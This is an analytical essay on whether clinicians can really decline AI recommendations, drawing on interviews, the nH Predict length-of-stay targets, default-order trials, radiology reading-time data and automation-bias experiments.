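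*The Perceived Influence of AI on the Craftsmanship of Physicians* (Lamberts, Brinkman and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews with 20 hospital physicians in the Netherlands, followed by two focus groups of 15 people, which included hospital staff, policymakers and AI developers. It defines craftsmanship as the skills, judgment and commitment that good work requires, together with the working conditions that make it possible. The physicians thought AI could support reflection and free up time for patients, but they expected mixed effects on knowledge and experience and mostly negative effects on autonomy. They accepted software for standardised decisions but worried that treating its outputs as the norm would leave less room to contest or deviate from them. A radiologist remarked that with a protocol, "a human can argue why they deviate from it", whereas an algorithm does not recognise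 when it should.

A surgeon said doctors need "flight hours" that no book or video can replace. Others thought AI might make some memorised knowledge unnecessary. If so, losing a skill would matter only where clinicians still need it to check the software or to work when it fails.

These are perceptions, not measurements of lost skill, and few of the physicians actively used AI in routine care. The interviewers didn't define "AI", so one physician may have been describing a chatbot and another a tool that reads scans. The project's partners, which included three hospitals, an AI company and a section of the Dutch emergency physicians' society, supplied the interviewees' contact details. That mix of partners makes a uniform bias for or against AI less likely than in the union's survey, but physicians still have an interest in the value of their expertise.

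A right to decline would preserve skill only if clinicians used it, or at least formed their own view before accepting an output. Omeljančiuk and colleagues cite research in which clinicians tended to accept software uncritically when it agreed with their first impression. The researchers estimated that this produced false confirmation in 5–30% of decisions, depending on how accurate the clinician and the system were. A right to decline would not help in these cases, because the clinician would see no reason to use it. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement, an American patient-safety organisation, calls reliance on clinicians alone to check AI "an unreliable safety strategy", according to *Nurses Are Being Asked to Use AI Tools They Don't Trust*, a survey article on Nurse.org.

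### Three difficult overrides

Funer and Wiesing do not treat autonomy as a privilege. On their account, a physician who dismisses every sepsis alert without looking at the patient is not exercising autonomy, because the physician has no argument about the patient. Omeljančiuk and colleagues likewise call it a failure of professional responsibility to refuse a tool without justification when evidence shows that it reduces error. The hospital should therefore be free to act on the failure to examine patients, but it should also find out what caused the habit. If the cause is alert fatigue, disciplining one physician will not stop colleagues from developing it too.

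Overrides based on prejudice are harder to deal with. Suppose a nurse discounts a warning about a patient in severe pain because the nurse believes that people of the patient's ethnicity exaggerate. Funer and Wiesing allow a physician to depart from a recommendation because of the patient's characteristics, preferences and abilities, but not because of shortcomings in the physician's reasoning, so the override deserves no protection. Yet the nurse could sincerely attribute it to the patient's demeanour, the kind of bedside evidence that the union says software misses. A single case might not show whether prejudice was the reason, but comparing the nurse's overrides across many patients could, so people who care about discrimination also have a reason to want overrides recorded. The same record could show that a nurse was right to override a biased model. The California Nurses Association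 illustrates the danger of such models with algorithms that disadvantaged Black patients.

In the third case, a nurse examines a patient after surgery, reasonably attributes a fever to the operation and declines a sepsis alert. The patient has sepsis and dies, and would have lived if the nurse had followed the alert. Defenders of the right to decline have to accept that it will sometimes protect a nurse who makes this decision. They argue that the hospital should judge the nurse by what a competent colleague could have known at the time, as it would if the nurse had followed a mistaken alert and the treatment had killed the patient. If the hospital punishes nurses only for wrongly declining an alert, other nurses will learn to comply, including when a patient has a catheter like the one Hart saw.

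This defence justifies the individual nurse's decision, but not necessarily a rule protecting the right to decline. Suppose nurses decline 100 such alerts, all for plausible reasons, and these decisions save four patients from a fatal treatment but lead to the deaths of ten others. Each nurse may have acted reasonably, but patients would be safer if the hospital limited nurses' discretion. Funer and Wiesing's account would support that limit, though it would support the nurses if the numbers were reversed. A union that valued autonomy as a privilege could defend it regardless of how many patients died, but anyone who defends it for the patients' sake has to let the hospital review what happened after each declined alert.

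## Whether efficiency targets and defaults leave a real choice

Hospitals seldom forbid overrides outright, but efficiency targets and default pathways can discourage them. How strongly they do so depends on what the hospital measures, what happens to clinicians who miss the targets, and how many minutes an override takes.

### How a target reaches one decision

Efficiency targets influence clinicians' choices most directly through pay. American radiology departments often measure work in relative value units, which assign a fixed number of points to each type of scan or procedure. *Radiologic Windchill* (2025), a review of the pressures on radiologists, criticises payment by these units because it does not account for time pressure, difficult cases or technical disruptions. A radiologist also earns the same points for accepting a software flag at a glance as for spending several minutes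 establishing that it is wrong, so anyone whose pay or appraisal depends on points gets no credit for the extra checking.

A department can also build expected time savings into its staffing. Suppose managers think software will cut reading time by 10% and schedule 10% fewer radiologist hours. The radiologists then have to read the same scans in less time whether or not the software helps. The evidence for such forecasts is sparse. According to *Radiologists Urge Economic Realism in AI Adoption*, a news article from the Radiological Society of North America, Isabel Molwitz and colleagues found that only 1% of 1,879 AI studies quantified economic outcomes. Molwitz advised buyers not to rely on vendors' claims about time savings.

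Some users report that AI adds to their work. Andrew Moriarity, who heads a radiology practice in Michigan and describes himself as an AI optimist, told Issue Number One, a journalism site at the City University of New York, "I have to make more decisions every single day because of the AI." If a department has already cut the hours, its radiologists must save time somewhere, and checking is easy to cut because nobody notices a skipped check.

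Managers may have good reasons to track agreement rates, since a very low rate can reveal a poor tool or a clinician who ignores a good one. But making the rate a target can require clinicians to accept wrong outputs. Suppose software produces 200 outputs in a month and 20 of them are wrong. A clinician who judged every case correctly would agree with 180, or 90%. If the hospital expects 95%, that clinician has to accept ten wrong outputs. This happens whenever the target is higher than the software's accuracy, which a hospital cannot know without testing the software on its own patients.

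Finally, an employer can tell staff to stay close to the software's prediction. The best-documented example comes from a health insurer, not a hospital.

### The nH Predict targets

Medicare Advantage plans are private insurance plans that provide Medicare benefits. Medicare is the US public programme mainly for people over 65. Many plans pay naviHealth to manage care after a hospital stay. UnitedHealth Group, the largest insurer in this market, bought naviHealth in 2020. NaviHealth's tool, nH Predict, compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million earlier patients, and estimates how many days the patient will need in a nursing home. NaviHealth's staff decide whether the plan keeps paying. They do not treat the patient, but many patients cannot afford to stay once payment stops.

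Ross and Herman (2023), reporting for the health news outlet STAT, obtained internal documents that set targets for the case managers who follow these patients. In 2022, case managers were to keep their patients' stays within 3% of the days nH Predict had estimated. In 2023, the allowance fell to less than 1%. It applied to the combined total, so ten patients with 100 predicted days between them could stay for no more than 101. Former case managers said they could be disciplined for missing the target, even when Medicare's rules justified the extra days. One of them, the occupational therapist Amber Lynch, said naviHealth fired her for failing to meet performance goals, including this one. She had also missed paperwork deadlines, which she blamed on her caseload, so her dismissal can't be attributed to the target alone.

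A naviHealth spokesperson did not deny that the target existed. The spokesperson said it drew on company-wide data and was one of several measures, and that supervisors looked for the reasons when employees missed it. The company also said it did not apply the figure to any individual patient's care. The dispute is therefore about what happened to employees who missed the target.

Whether the target applied to the company or to one employee matters a great deal, as rough arithmetic shows. One case manager whom Ross and Herman observed had 27 patients, including a man with a predicted stay of 17 days. If all 27 had the same prediction, the total would be 459 days and the 1% allowance about four and a half days. If the predictions were right on average, but individual stays varied around them with a standard deviation of seven days, the standard deviation of the total would be about 36 days.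 The total would then exceed the allowance by chance about 45% of the time. For 10,000 patients, the allowance would be 1,700 days and the standard deviation only 700, so the total would exceed the allowance by chance less than 1% of the time. A 1% target could be a reasonable check on a whole company's forecasts, but it is almost useless for judging one employee, who could meet it every month only by moving discharge dates.

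According to Ross and Herman, the target did appear in a document listing a case manager's performance goals for 2023, and a presentation tracked case managers against it each month. The 2023 document also counted short stays, including those that ended because the patient quickly went back to hospital. If those stays lowered the total, as seems likely, a patient's relapse would have made the target easier for the case manager to meet.

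The predictions may not be right even on average. The tool was trained on how long earlier patients stayed, and Berkeley researcher Ziad Obermeyer told Ross and Herman that people also leave nursing homes because they cannot pay or have poor insurance. A prediction can therefore closely match past stays and still be shorter than patients need.

One naviHealth training document covered how case managers should respond to a nurse who thought a patient was unsafe to leave. They were to explain that the projection was based on comparable patients and ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" This is Meehl's broken-leg question, and it is fair if the case manager is free to accept a good answer. NaviHealth said the document was meant to draw out evidence for a longer stay. Former employees said that managers resisted longer stays and questioned whether people who kept requesting them needed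 retraining. In internal messages from 2021, staff complained that the company had stopped paying for patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics. Several of the same former employees thought the tool was useful, and one supported the aim of getting people home sooner, since infections are less likely there.

UnitedHealth Group gives a different account in its *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). The company says that about 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, may approve care but may not deny it. Only physicians can deny care, and naviHealth employs about 122 of them. The company maintains that they do so without relying on nH Predict. Coordinators use the tool to plan for discharge and to help choose review dates for each case.

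Even if this is accurate, coordinators could still have faced the pressure that former staff described. A coordinator who thinks the prediction is too short can authorise a longer stay, but the extra days count against the coordinator under the target, whereas a physician's denial keeps the total down. The company could truthfully say that physicians made every denial even if the target influenced which cases reached them. According to Ross and Herman, one supervisor also told staff that a physician who often rejected their recommendations "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A naviHealth manager replied that its physicians are trained to read the whole file.

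### What the lawsuit has settled so far

Families of patients sued UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota in November 2023, and the case is still not close to trial. In February 2025, the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. Two contract claims survived, and both depend on whether UnitedHealth kept a promise in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. A verdict for the families would therefore not establish that a 1% target is unlawful or that the predictions were bad.

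However, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents going back to November 2017, before it began using the tool, on how care coordinators and medical directors were evaluated, paid and disciplined. These records are the evidence most relevant to the target because they could show whether people who missed it were penalized. The company does not have to produce the tool's source code or data. The order also cites a 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. That comparison cannot separate the effect of the software from the effect of hiring a company whose business was managing this care.

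In May, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gave the families until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to treat the case as a class action, and set the trial-ready date at about 6 December 2027. In August, UnitedHealth asked for permission to add a defence based on a doctrine that limits challenges to rates filed with regulators. The families opposed this in *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), arguing mainly that the company had waited too long.

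Reports of the case often repeat that nH Predict has a "90% error rate". In *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, Potter (2026), a critic of the insurance industry who still treats the figure with care, traces it to the complaint. The complaint alleges that about 90% of appealed denials were reversed, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so we can't infer from their reversal rate how many of the other denials were wrong.

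Hospitals have a financial interest in shorter stays too, and some now compare their physicians' expected discharge dates with a software prediction. *Health system slashes LOS with Epic-linked AI predictive analytics* (Siwicki, 2026) describes how teams at Hartford HealthCare in Connecticut agree on a discharge date for each patient, determined by a physician, and compare it with the software's estimate. They then discuss the reasons for any difference. Stays became about 5% shorter, although the hospitals had also reorganised their rounds and assigned physicians to particular units. Hartford helped create the company that makes the software, so it has an interest in the software's success.

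Siwicki reports no target for individual physicians at Hartford, a large difference from the naviHealth documents. A physician there who expects a longer stay must explain why to colleagues who know the patient. But the stated purpose of these discussions is to reduce unnecessarily long stays, so the pressure is mostly toward earlier discharge. A physician whose discharge date is earlier than the software's may face fewer questions, although sending a patient home too soon can be the more dangerous mistake.

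### Who keeps the time that software saves

Ruthven and Agten argue that employers and vendors, not salaried radiologists, will keep the productivity gains from AI. In a hypothetical department, a salaried radiologist reads 80 scans a day, and software makes it possible to read 88. If the department raises its target to 88, the employer gets eight more scans a day and pays part of their value to the vendor. The radiologist makes more decisions in the same hours for the same salary.

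This affects pay and also the freedom to decline. At 80 scans, the radiologist would have had spare time to question the software's doubtful outputs, but at 88 that time is gone, and the department may not notice the loss. Some of the German physicians whom Grosser and colleagues interviewed expected savings to turn into cost pressure in much this way. Eliot Siegel, a radiologist at the University of Maryland who wrote a commentary on the review by Molwitz and colleagues, told RSNA that automating paperwork could instead give radiologists more time for difficult diagnoses and for patients. Software makes either outcome possible, and the department chooses between them when it sets its scan target.

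The prediction probably fits salaried radiologists better than others. Partners who own their practice share its profits, and a radiologist who earns a fee for each scan gains from speed until the payer cuts the fee. Radiologists are also scarce, so they can bargain for some of the benefit or leave. When scans wait days to be read, much of the gain may go to patients, who get their results sooner, and that is a good reason for a hospital to buy the software. Those patients still need the hospital to allow enough time for someone to catch the software's errors.

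### Why people keep the default

A preset option influences clinicians in three ways even if nobody mentions a target. Keeping it saves effort. It also looks like advice, because clinicians may reasonably assume that a committee with time to read the evidence chose it for a reason. And departing from it can require an explanation, which adds to the personal risk of an override.

Doctors who accept a default are not necessarily being careless. A doctor with no strong view about a routine choice may be right to leave it as the hospital set it. Two randomised trials give an idea of how strongly defaults can affect decisions, though neither tested an AI recommendation.

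Courtright, Madden and colleagues (2024), in *Default palliative care consultation for seriously ill hospitalized patients*, studied patients aged 65 or older with advanced lung disease, dementia or kidney failure. Palliative care specialists treat pain and other symptoms and help patients decide what care they want. Normally, a hospital doctor had to request a consultation. Under the trial's default, the system ordered one for every eligible patient, and the doctor could cancel it. The trial's registration, *Randomized Evaluation of Default Access to Palliative Services* (2016), listed 11 planned hospitals. Hospitals switched to the default at different times in random order (a stepped-wedge design), so researchers could compare patients before and after each switch while allowing for changes over time.

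The share of patients who received a consultation rose from 16.6% to 43.9%, according to *Pregnancy Can Turn Deadly Before Prenatal Care Begins*, a news digest from Penn LDI, a University of Pennsylvania health policy institute. Consultations also happened sooner. The default did not significantly shorten hospital stays, which averaged about five days in both groups.

HealthDay's *'Default' Orders for Palliative Care Speed Relief for Hospital Patients in Pain* reports that doctors cancelled fewer than 10% of the default orders. Katherine Courtright took this to mean that clinicians generally found the approach acceptable. That is plausible, but cancellations alone cannot show whether doctors agreed with an order or simply left it in place. Before consultations became the default, most doctors had not requested one for similar patients. Many of them probably had no objection to palliative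 care but had not thought of it or found the time to ask. A default suits this problem because it supplies care that doctors are willing to give but tend to forget.

More than nine in ten orders stood, yet fewer than half of the patients saw a specialist, perhaps because the trial did not require hospitals to hire more of them. The default changed what doctors did without adding staff to provide the consultations. A hospital that makes a sepsis bundle or an AI-drafted radiology report the default is also limited by its staffing when it relies on people to check the result.

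Penn Medicine's *Scalable strategy increases inpatient palliative care* reports that, in a planned secondary analysis, patients who received a consultation only because of the default had stays an estimated 9.6% shorter. More patients also went to hospice care, with no effect on mortality. The estimate for this subgroup does not alter the main result that stays were about the same length across the whole group.

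The second trial used a default to reduce care. Patients whose cancer has spread often receive short courses of radiotherapy to relieve pain. Some doctors ordered imaging before every daily session to check the patient's position, which guidelines considered unnecessary for pain-relief treatment. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania introduced a default order that omitted daily imaging. The stepped-wedge trial took place between 2016 and 2018 and included 21 radiation oncologists, 1,019 adults and 1,188 courses of treatment, according to HealthLeaders. The proportion of courses with daily imaging fell from 68% to 32%, according to PC3I, the university's centre for innovation in cancer care.

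After the change, doctors still used daily imaging in almost a third of courses, so many evidently could and did depart from the default. Some may have had a clinical reason, such as a tumour close to the spine, and others may have kept an old habit. The trial shows that a default can change practice substantially without removing the alternative, at least when the choice is routine and the doctor has time to make it.

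Both trials applied a fixed rule to a broad group of patients. An AI system can set a different default for each patient, and its errors may be harder to anticipate. A doctor who disagrees with a fixed rule can learn where it fails and watch for those cases, but may have to learn again when an update changes an AI model.

### Preselected orders, soft stops and hard stops

The screen's design determines how much work it takes to disagree. The table compares four common designs, including active choice, in which no option is preselected and the clinician has to pick one.

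| Design | What the clinician must do to decline | If the clinician does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Preselected order | Notice the order and cancel or change it | The recommended care goes ahead |
| Active choice | Pick a different option | The request stays open until someone chooses |
| Soft stop | Acknowledge a warning or give a reason | The clinician's own order waits |
| Hard stop | Change the order, or find someone who can lift the block | The clinician's own order does not go ahead |

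The main danger of a preselected order is that a clinician can accept it without realising there was a decision to make, so a low cancellation rate is hard to interpret. Active choice makes clinicians consider the decision, but it takes time in every case, including the many in which the default would have been fine. It can also steer them through the options it offers. *A Pragmatic Trial of an Active Choice Nudge* (2023), a registered trial at six University of Pennsylvania hospitals, prompts clinicians either to provide palliative care themselves or to call a specialist. This leaves them a real choice about who provides the care but pushes them firmly towards ensuring that it is provided.

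How easily clinicians can pass a soft stop depends on what it requires. If one click is enough, clinicians with alert fatigue will click without reading. If the system requires a written reason, fewer people will pass it casually, but those with a good reason also lose time. *Algorithm-based palliative care in patients with cancer* describes a trial at 15 cancer clinics in Tennessee in which an algorithm in the electronic record identified patients with advanced disease and the system made a palliative care referral the default. Clinicians could opt out but had to justify doing so. Hospitals can learn from written reasons, but whether requiring them also deters justified overrides depends on how long they take to write and who reads them.

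Unlike a default, a hard stop takes the decision away from the person at the screen. That can be right when there are almost no legitimate exceptions, as with a dose a hundred times the usual maximum. It is a poor fit for a treatment that is right for most patients but dangerous for some. If a hard stop had required the standard infusion in Hart's case, he would have needed someone with the authority to lift it, and the patient would have had to wait. A hard stop gives discretion to whoever can override it, so its safety depends on how quickly that person responds, including at night.

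### What ten overrides cost in a shift

Small differences in effort add up when a clinician repeats them all day. A hypothetical radiologist who spends six minutes on each scan can read 80 in an eight-hour shift if nothing goes wrong. Accepting the software's output takes half a minute of those six, but declining it takes four minutes because the radiologist has to look again, check an earlier scan and record a reason.

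Each override therefore adds three and a half minutes. Ten justified overrides add 35 minutes, the time needed for about six scans, so the radiologist finishes 74 instead of 80, about 7% fewer. If the department pays by volume, the radiologist loses the fee or the points for six scans. If it pays a salary but expects 80, the radiologist appears slow. In both cases, the department's figures don't show that ten patients have more accurate reports.

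The radiologist can hide the shortfall by staying 35 minutes late or by taking half a minute from each of the other 70 scans. The second option leaves less time for patients whose scans needed no override. A third option is to accept some of the ten outputs that the radiologist believes are wrong. Few would do this with a plainly dangerous error, but the temptation is greater with a small doubtful finding that will probably lead only to another scan.

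The example understates the extra time because it assumes that the radiologist knows which ten outputs deserve four minutes. Some checks end in agreement. If the radiologist also spends four minutes on ten outputs that turn out to be correct, the extra time doubles to 70 minutes, or nearly 12 scans. A department that allowed time only for recorded overrides would not count those checks, although they are part of finding the errors.

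Supporters of default pathways can fairly reply that six patients now wait longer. The example shows that overrides burden the radiologist and delay patients further down the worklist, while the hospital's target treats them as lost output. It does not show that every override is worth the delay. If a better screen cut the time to decline from four minutes to two, the ten overrides would add 15 minutes, enough time for two and a half scans. Lowering the expected number from 80 to 74 would help the radiologist about as much, without making anyone faster.

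### Tired clinicians may ignore the software

Overworked clinicians do not always do what software recommends. In a 2026 emergency department trial, doctors stopped using an AI tool as their shifts progressed. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the study, which appeared in Nature Medicine. For four weeks, researchers followed 1,138 patients in two parallel units of a busy hospital. Physicians in one unit could consult SHAKED, a decision support system built from several large language models, while the other unit worked as usual.

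Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, and the researchers detected no adverse events. Yet physicians' use of the system fell from 68% to 30% of opportunities over the study. The odds that a physician would open it fell by 28% with each additional hour on shift. Patients in both units spent an average of 4.9 hours in the department. Consultations with other specialists were about nine minutes shorter with the system, but this difference could easily have been due to chance.

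The odds that a physician would open the software fell by 28% with each hour of a shift. If a physician opened it for 68% of patients at the start, that figure would drop to about 36% after four hours and 13% after eight. Yesil attributes this decline to fatigue, which is a likely cause, but crowding in the department and a backlog of unfinished notes would also build up over a shift. Use also fell over the four weeks, perhaps partly because the novelty faded. Physicians did keep using the system selectively. The odds that they would open it were about three times as high for radiology consultations, where they may have found it more helpful.

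These results count against the simple claim that tiredness makes people obey machines. They are easier to reconcile with the default trials, because in each case people tended to choose the option that took less work. Physicians had to open SHAKED to use it, so ignoring it took no effort, whereas a preselected order stands unless they cancel it. A tired doctor might therefore ignore an optional tool but sign a preselected order.

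That explanation is an inference from separate studies, since no single trial compared the two designs at different hours of a shift. If it is right, low use of a hospital's optional tools does not rule out automation bias. Critics of defaults also cannot assume that removing one will produce careful independent judgment, because clinicians may instead ignore the advice, including correct warnings that would have helped patients.

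### When a default is a nudge and when it is a command

Behavioural economists call a default a nudge when it steers people towards one option but leaves the others easy to choose. The radiotherapy default fits that description well, since doctors still ordered daily imaging in about a third of courses. The palliative care default probably fits too, although the low number of cancellations could reflect either real agreement or inattention.

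A default works as a command when the person facing it cannot practically decline. The obstacle can be a penalty, as former naviHealth case managers described, or a lack of time. A radiologist who already has to stay late to meet the day's target has little real choice, even if the screen has a clear "decline" button. A strongly worded recommendation can still be a nudge if a clinician can decline it in a few seconds and nobody counts the refusal as a fault.

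The same default can also be a nudge for some staff and effectively binding for others. A senior physician may easily cancel a preselected order, while a new nurse on the same ward needs to ask that physician first. Hospitals will miss this difference if they judge a default by its effect on physicians. They will also miss it if they judge by average override rates, because a few confident people may account for most of the overrides.

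Managers could test whether a default leaves a real choice by comparing how often clinicians override it for similar patients on quiet and busy shifts. If clinicians decline one recommendation in ten when the department is quiet and one in thirty when it is full, lack of time is probably preventing some overrides. The hospital would still have to find out whether those overrides would have been correct.

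## Whether high-volume radiology leaves room to disagree

Radiologists sign their own reports, so unlike Adam Hart, they can reject what software suggests without persuading anyone else. But they may lack the time to do so. How long disagreeing takes depends partly on whether the software reorders the worklist, marks findings on the image or drafts the report.

### Three ways software enters the reading room

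When software moves suspicious scans to the top of the worklist, a radiologist can override the order with one click by opening a different scan first. But the evidence for doing so is usually in a scan that nobody has opened yet. If the software wrongly leaves a patient's scan near the bottom, the patient waits, and the radiologist sees no recommendation to reject.

Some systems also label some scans as normal. In the German breast-screening programme described in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on scans with this label and 30 seconds on unclassified ones. Much of the difference is probably because normal scans are easier to read. The researchers also could not time readings in the comparison group. Readings took longest, a median of 99 seconds, when a "safety net" prompted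 radiologists to reconsider a scan they had judged normal.

To reject a finding that software has marked, a radiologist has to examine the spot and decide that it is, say, an ordinary blood vessel. Reporting something the software did not mark means finding it without a prompt. *The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists* timed 11 radiologists on 18,680 chest X-rays in 2021, with the software's results visible for two months and hidden for another two. When the software had found nothing, showing its results cut the average reading time from 13.1 to 10.8 seconds. When it had found something, showing them made no difference to reading time. The time savings therefore came from scans on which the software found nothing, where a radiologist gets no help in noticing what it missed.

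When software drafts the report, its interpretation is the default, because the draft becomes the official report if the radiologist signs it unchanged. To correct a wrong sentence, the radiologist has to notice it, check the image and rewrite the text. Omissions are harder to catch because there is no sentence to question.

### The lung-clot study

The most detailed evidence from ordinary practice concerns pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) examines 117,063 scans for suspected clots, which 389 radiologists read at eight sites of an American health system between 2012 and 2024. The sites introduced detection software on different dates from August 2019 to July 2022. When the software detected a clot, it moved the scan to the top of the worklist, displayed an orange alert and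 offered a preview of the suspicious area.

The reordering seems to have mattered little. For the median radiologist, 99.7% of alerts arrived after the scan was open, so the software mostly served as a second opinion. When an alert did arrive before the scan was opened, it was typically about nine minutes ahead.

In the 53,880 scans for which the researchers had the software's output, radiologists agreed with 84% of its flags and 97% of its negative results. They rejected a flag in 1.7% of scans (roughly 940) and diagnosed a clot without a flag in 1.6% (roughly 850), so the two kinds of override were almost equally common. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues interpret the gap in agreement as a sign that radiologists accept negative results more readily than flags, but the counts suggest a simpler explanation. About nine in ten scans showed no clot, so even a radiologist who never looked at the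 software's output would agree with most of its negative results.

Radiologists rejected 30% of the software's flags in the first year and 12% by the second, after which the rate roughly levelled off. They diagnosed clots in about 10% of scans both before and after they began using the software.

Individual radiologists continued to differ widely. By the fifth year, the median radiologist rejected almost no flags, while those at the 95th percentile rejected about half. Some of this spread is probably due to chance. The median radiologist read 5.4 of these scans a month and so saw about seven flags a year. At that volume, three or four rejections would put someone near the top. Women rejected 12% of flags and men 18%. Years of experience made no clear difference.

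The researchers also divided radiologists into four groups by how often they moved the cursor over the preview image before signing. The group that did so for about a quarter of flags agreed with 91% of flags. The groups that did so least often (8% of flags) and most often (45%) both agreed with about 81%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the group that looked least was bypassing the software and the group that looked most was scrutinising it. If they are right, a hospital that judged radiologists by their agreement rate could not tell neglect from careful checking.

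Radiologists rejected 18.5% of flags during the day, 16.3% in the evening and 15.4% at night, differences small enough to be chance. The evening shift handled more than three times as many of these scans as the day shift. But the paper does not report how many radiologists were on duty or what else they had to read, so the time of day is a poor measure of workload pressure.

### Volume, deaths and follow-up scans

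Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the software may have made radiologists more productive. The average radiologist read 5.3 of these scans a month before it arrived and 10.4 afterwards. This count covers only one type of scan, a small part of most radiologists' work, and it could have risen because doctors ordered more of these scans or departments assigned them to fewer people. The time from a doctor's order to the diagnosis stayed at about 3.6 hours, but that includes the wait for the scanner, so it does not show how long radiologists spent reading.

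Deaths within 30 days rose from 4.3% of patients to 5.1%, although the paper describes mortality as roughly unchanged. That description fits deaths within a year, which went from 11.7% to 11.8%. The 30-day increase is about five standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be chance. The software may not be the cause, because the later period included the COVID-19 pandemic and the share of scans from emergency departments rose from 56% to 75%, so the patients may have been sicker. This descriptive comparison does not isolate the software's effect and cannot show that reading more scans was safe.

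Follow-up scans give limited evidence of what happened after a disagreement, because only 1,375 of 35,896 patients (3.8%) had another scan within 30 days. A chart caption in the same paper gives different totals, so these counts are uncertain. The reported percentages imply that the two groups in the table were very small.

| First scan | Approximate number with a second scan | Both found no clot on the second scan | Both found a clot | Only the radiologist found a clot |
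|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist diagnosed a clot that the software had not flagged | 48 | 54% | 15% | 31% |
| Radiologist rejected the software's flag | 26 | 65% | 31% | 4% |

These results do not show whether the radiologist or the AI was right about the first scan. A real clot may have gone by the second scan because doctors treat clots with blood thinners, and a patient whose first scan was clear may have developed one later. Patients who return for another scan also probably differ from those who do not. Still, about eight patients had a clot on the second scan after a radiologist had rejected an AI flag on the first. A hospital with access to the original images could check whether the radiologists had missed clots in those patients.

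### Learning or automation bias

The fall in rejected flags could mean that radiologists learned when to trust the software, or that they stopped checking it carefully. The rejection rate cannot distinguish the two. Suppose the software flags 100 scans each year, of which 88 contain a clot and 12 do not. In the first year, radiologists reject 30 flags, 12 of them wrong and 18 correct. In the second year, they reject only 12, which could be all the wrong flags or a mix of wrong and correct ones.

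If the 12 flags they reject are the wrong ones, the radiologists have learned, and 18 more patients get the right diagnosis. But they might instead reject two wrong flags and ten correct ones. They would then accept most flags of either kind, and ten people without a clot could receive blood thinners they do not need. Other explanations involve neither learning nor bias. The vendor improved the interface during the study, and the group of radiologists reading these scans changed. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues add that hospitals may have encouraged agreement to reduce missed diagnoses and liability.

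To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know which flags were right, for instance from experts who read the scans without seeing the software's output. They would also need to compare radiologists who had used the software for different lengths of time. Wang and Baiocchi (2026) propose a design for this comparison in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*. They define four effects, each as a comparison between groups at the same moment. The accuracy figures in the table are invented.

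| Effect | Comparison | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Always had the software, against never had it | 89% − 88% = +1 point |
| Immediate | Using it for the first time, against never had it | 92% − 88% = +4 points |
| Habituation | Always had it, against using it for the first time | 89% − 92% = −3 points |
| Skilling | Just lost it after long use, against never had it | 85% − 88% = −3 points |

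An ordinary trial would show only the global effect of one point, and its readers would conclude that the software helps slightly. They would not see that most of the initial benefit has disappeared with use, or that radiologists now do worse without the software than if they had never had it. In the lung-clot case, a positive habituation effect on accuracy would suggest learning, while a negative one, combined with fewer rejections of wrong flags, would suggest automation bias.

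Wang and Baiocchi would measure all four effects with a "stepped double wedge" trial, which randomly assigns some clinicians to use the software throughout, some never to use it, and the rest to start or stop at different dates. They reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with changes in users' behaviour over time. Their design has practical drawbacks, since a hospital would have to leave the software unchanged during the trial and withdraw it from some people who had come to rely on it. So far, they have tested the design in simulations. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues plan to estimate causal effects from the staggered rollout at the lung-clot sites, which provides part of such a design.

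### When the software is wrong

In reader experiments, the researchers know the correct answer, so there is no uncertainty about who was right. Concern about software misleading readers predates modern AI. According to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), earlier research found that wrong prompts from computer-aided detection software made readers miss cancers they had identified without it.

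In the best-known experiment, from 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from a new AI system. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the first ten ratings were all correct, to establish trust, and that 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the advice was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

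*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested how readers responded to real mistakes made by a commercial product. Ten readers from Britain's NHS breast-screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without the software and again with it six weeks later. The researchers had chosen the cases so that the software was wrong in 28 of them. Of the 14 cancers the software missed, readers detected a median of 71% without it and 39% with it, a difference of four or five cancers. Eye tracking showed that readers also paused on the images slightly less often when using the software.

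The readers sometimes rejected the software's marks, though. In 14 other cases, it marked something harmless, and readers were right more often with it (39%) than without it (21%). The researchers attribute this to a "quicker, more superficial review" of the false marks (quoted in Hall, 2026, *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*). Because everyone read without the software first, the experiment cannot rule out that readers were generally less inclined to recall patients in the second round, which would have produced both more missed cancers and fewer false alarms. The readers also had little experience of using AI, and those who know a product's weaknesses might do better.

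Rejecting the AI's marks on a mammogram takes time even when readers do it well. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in which the median reading took 25 seconds with no marks and 34 seconds with four or more. A vendor could make the software more sensitive so that it misses fewer cancers, but readers would then have more marks to examine.

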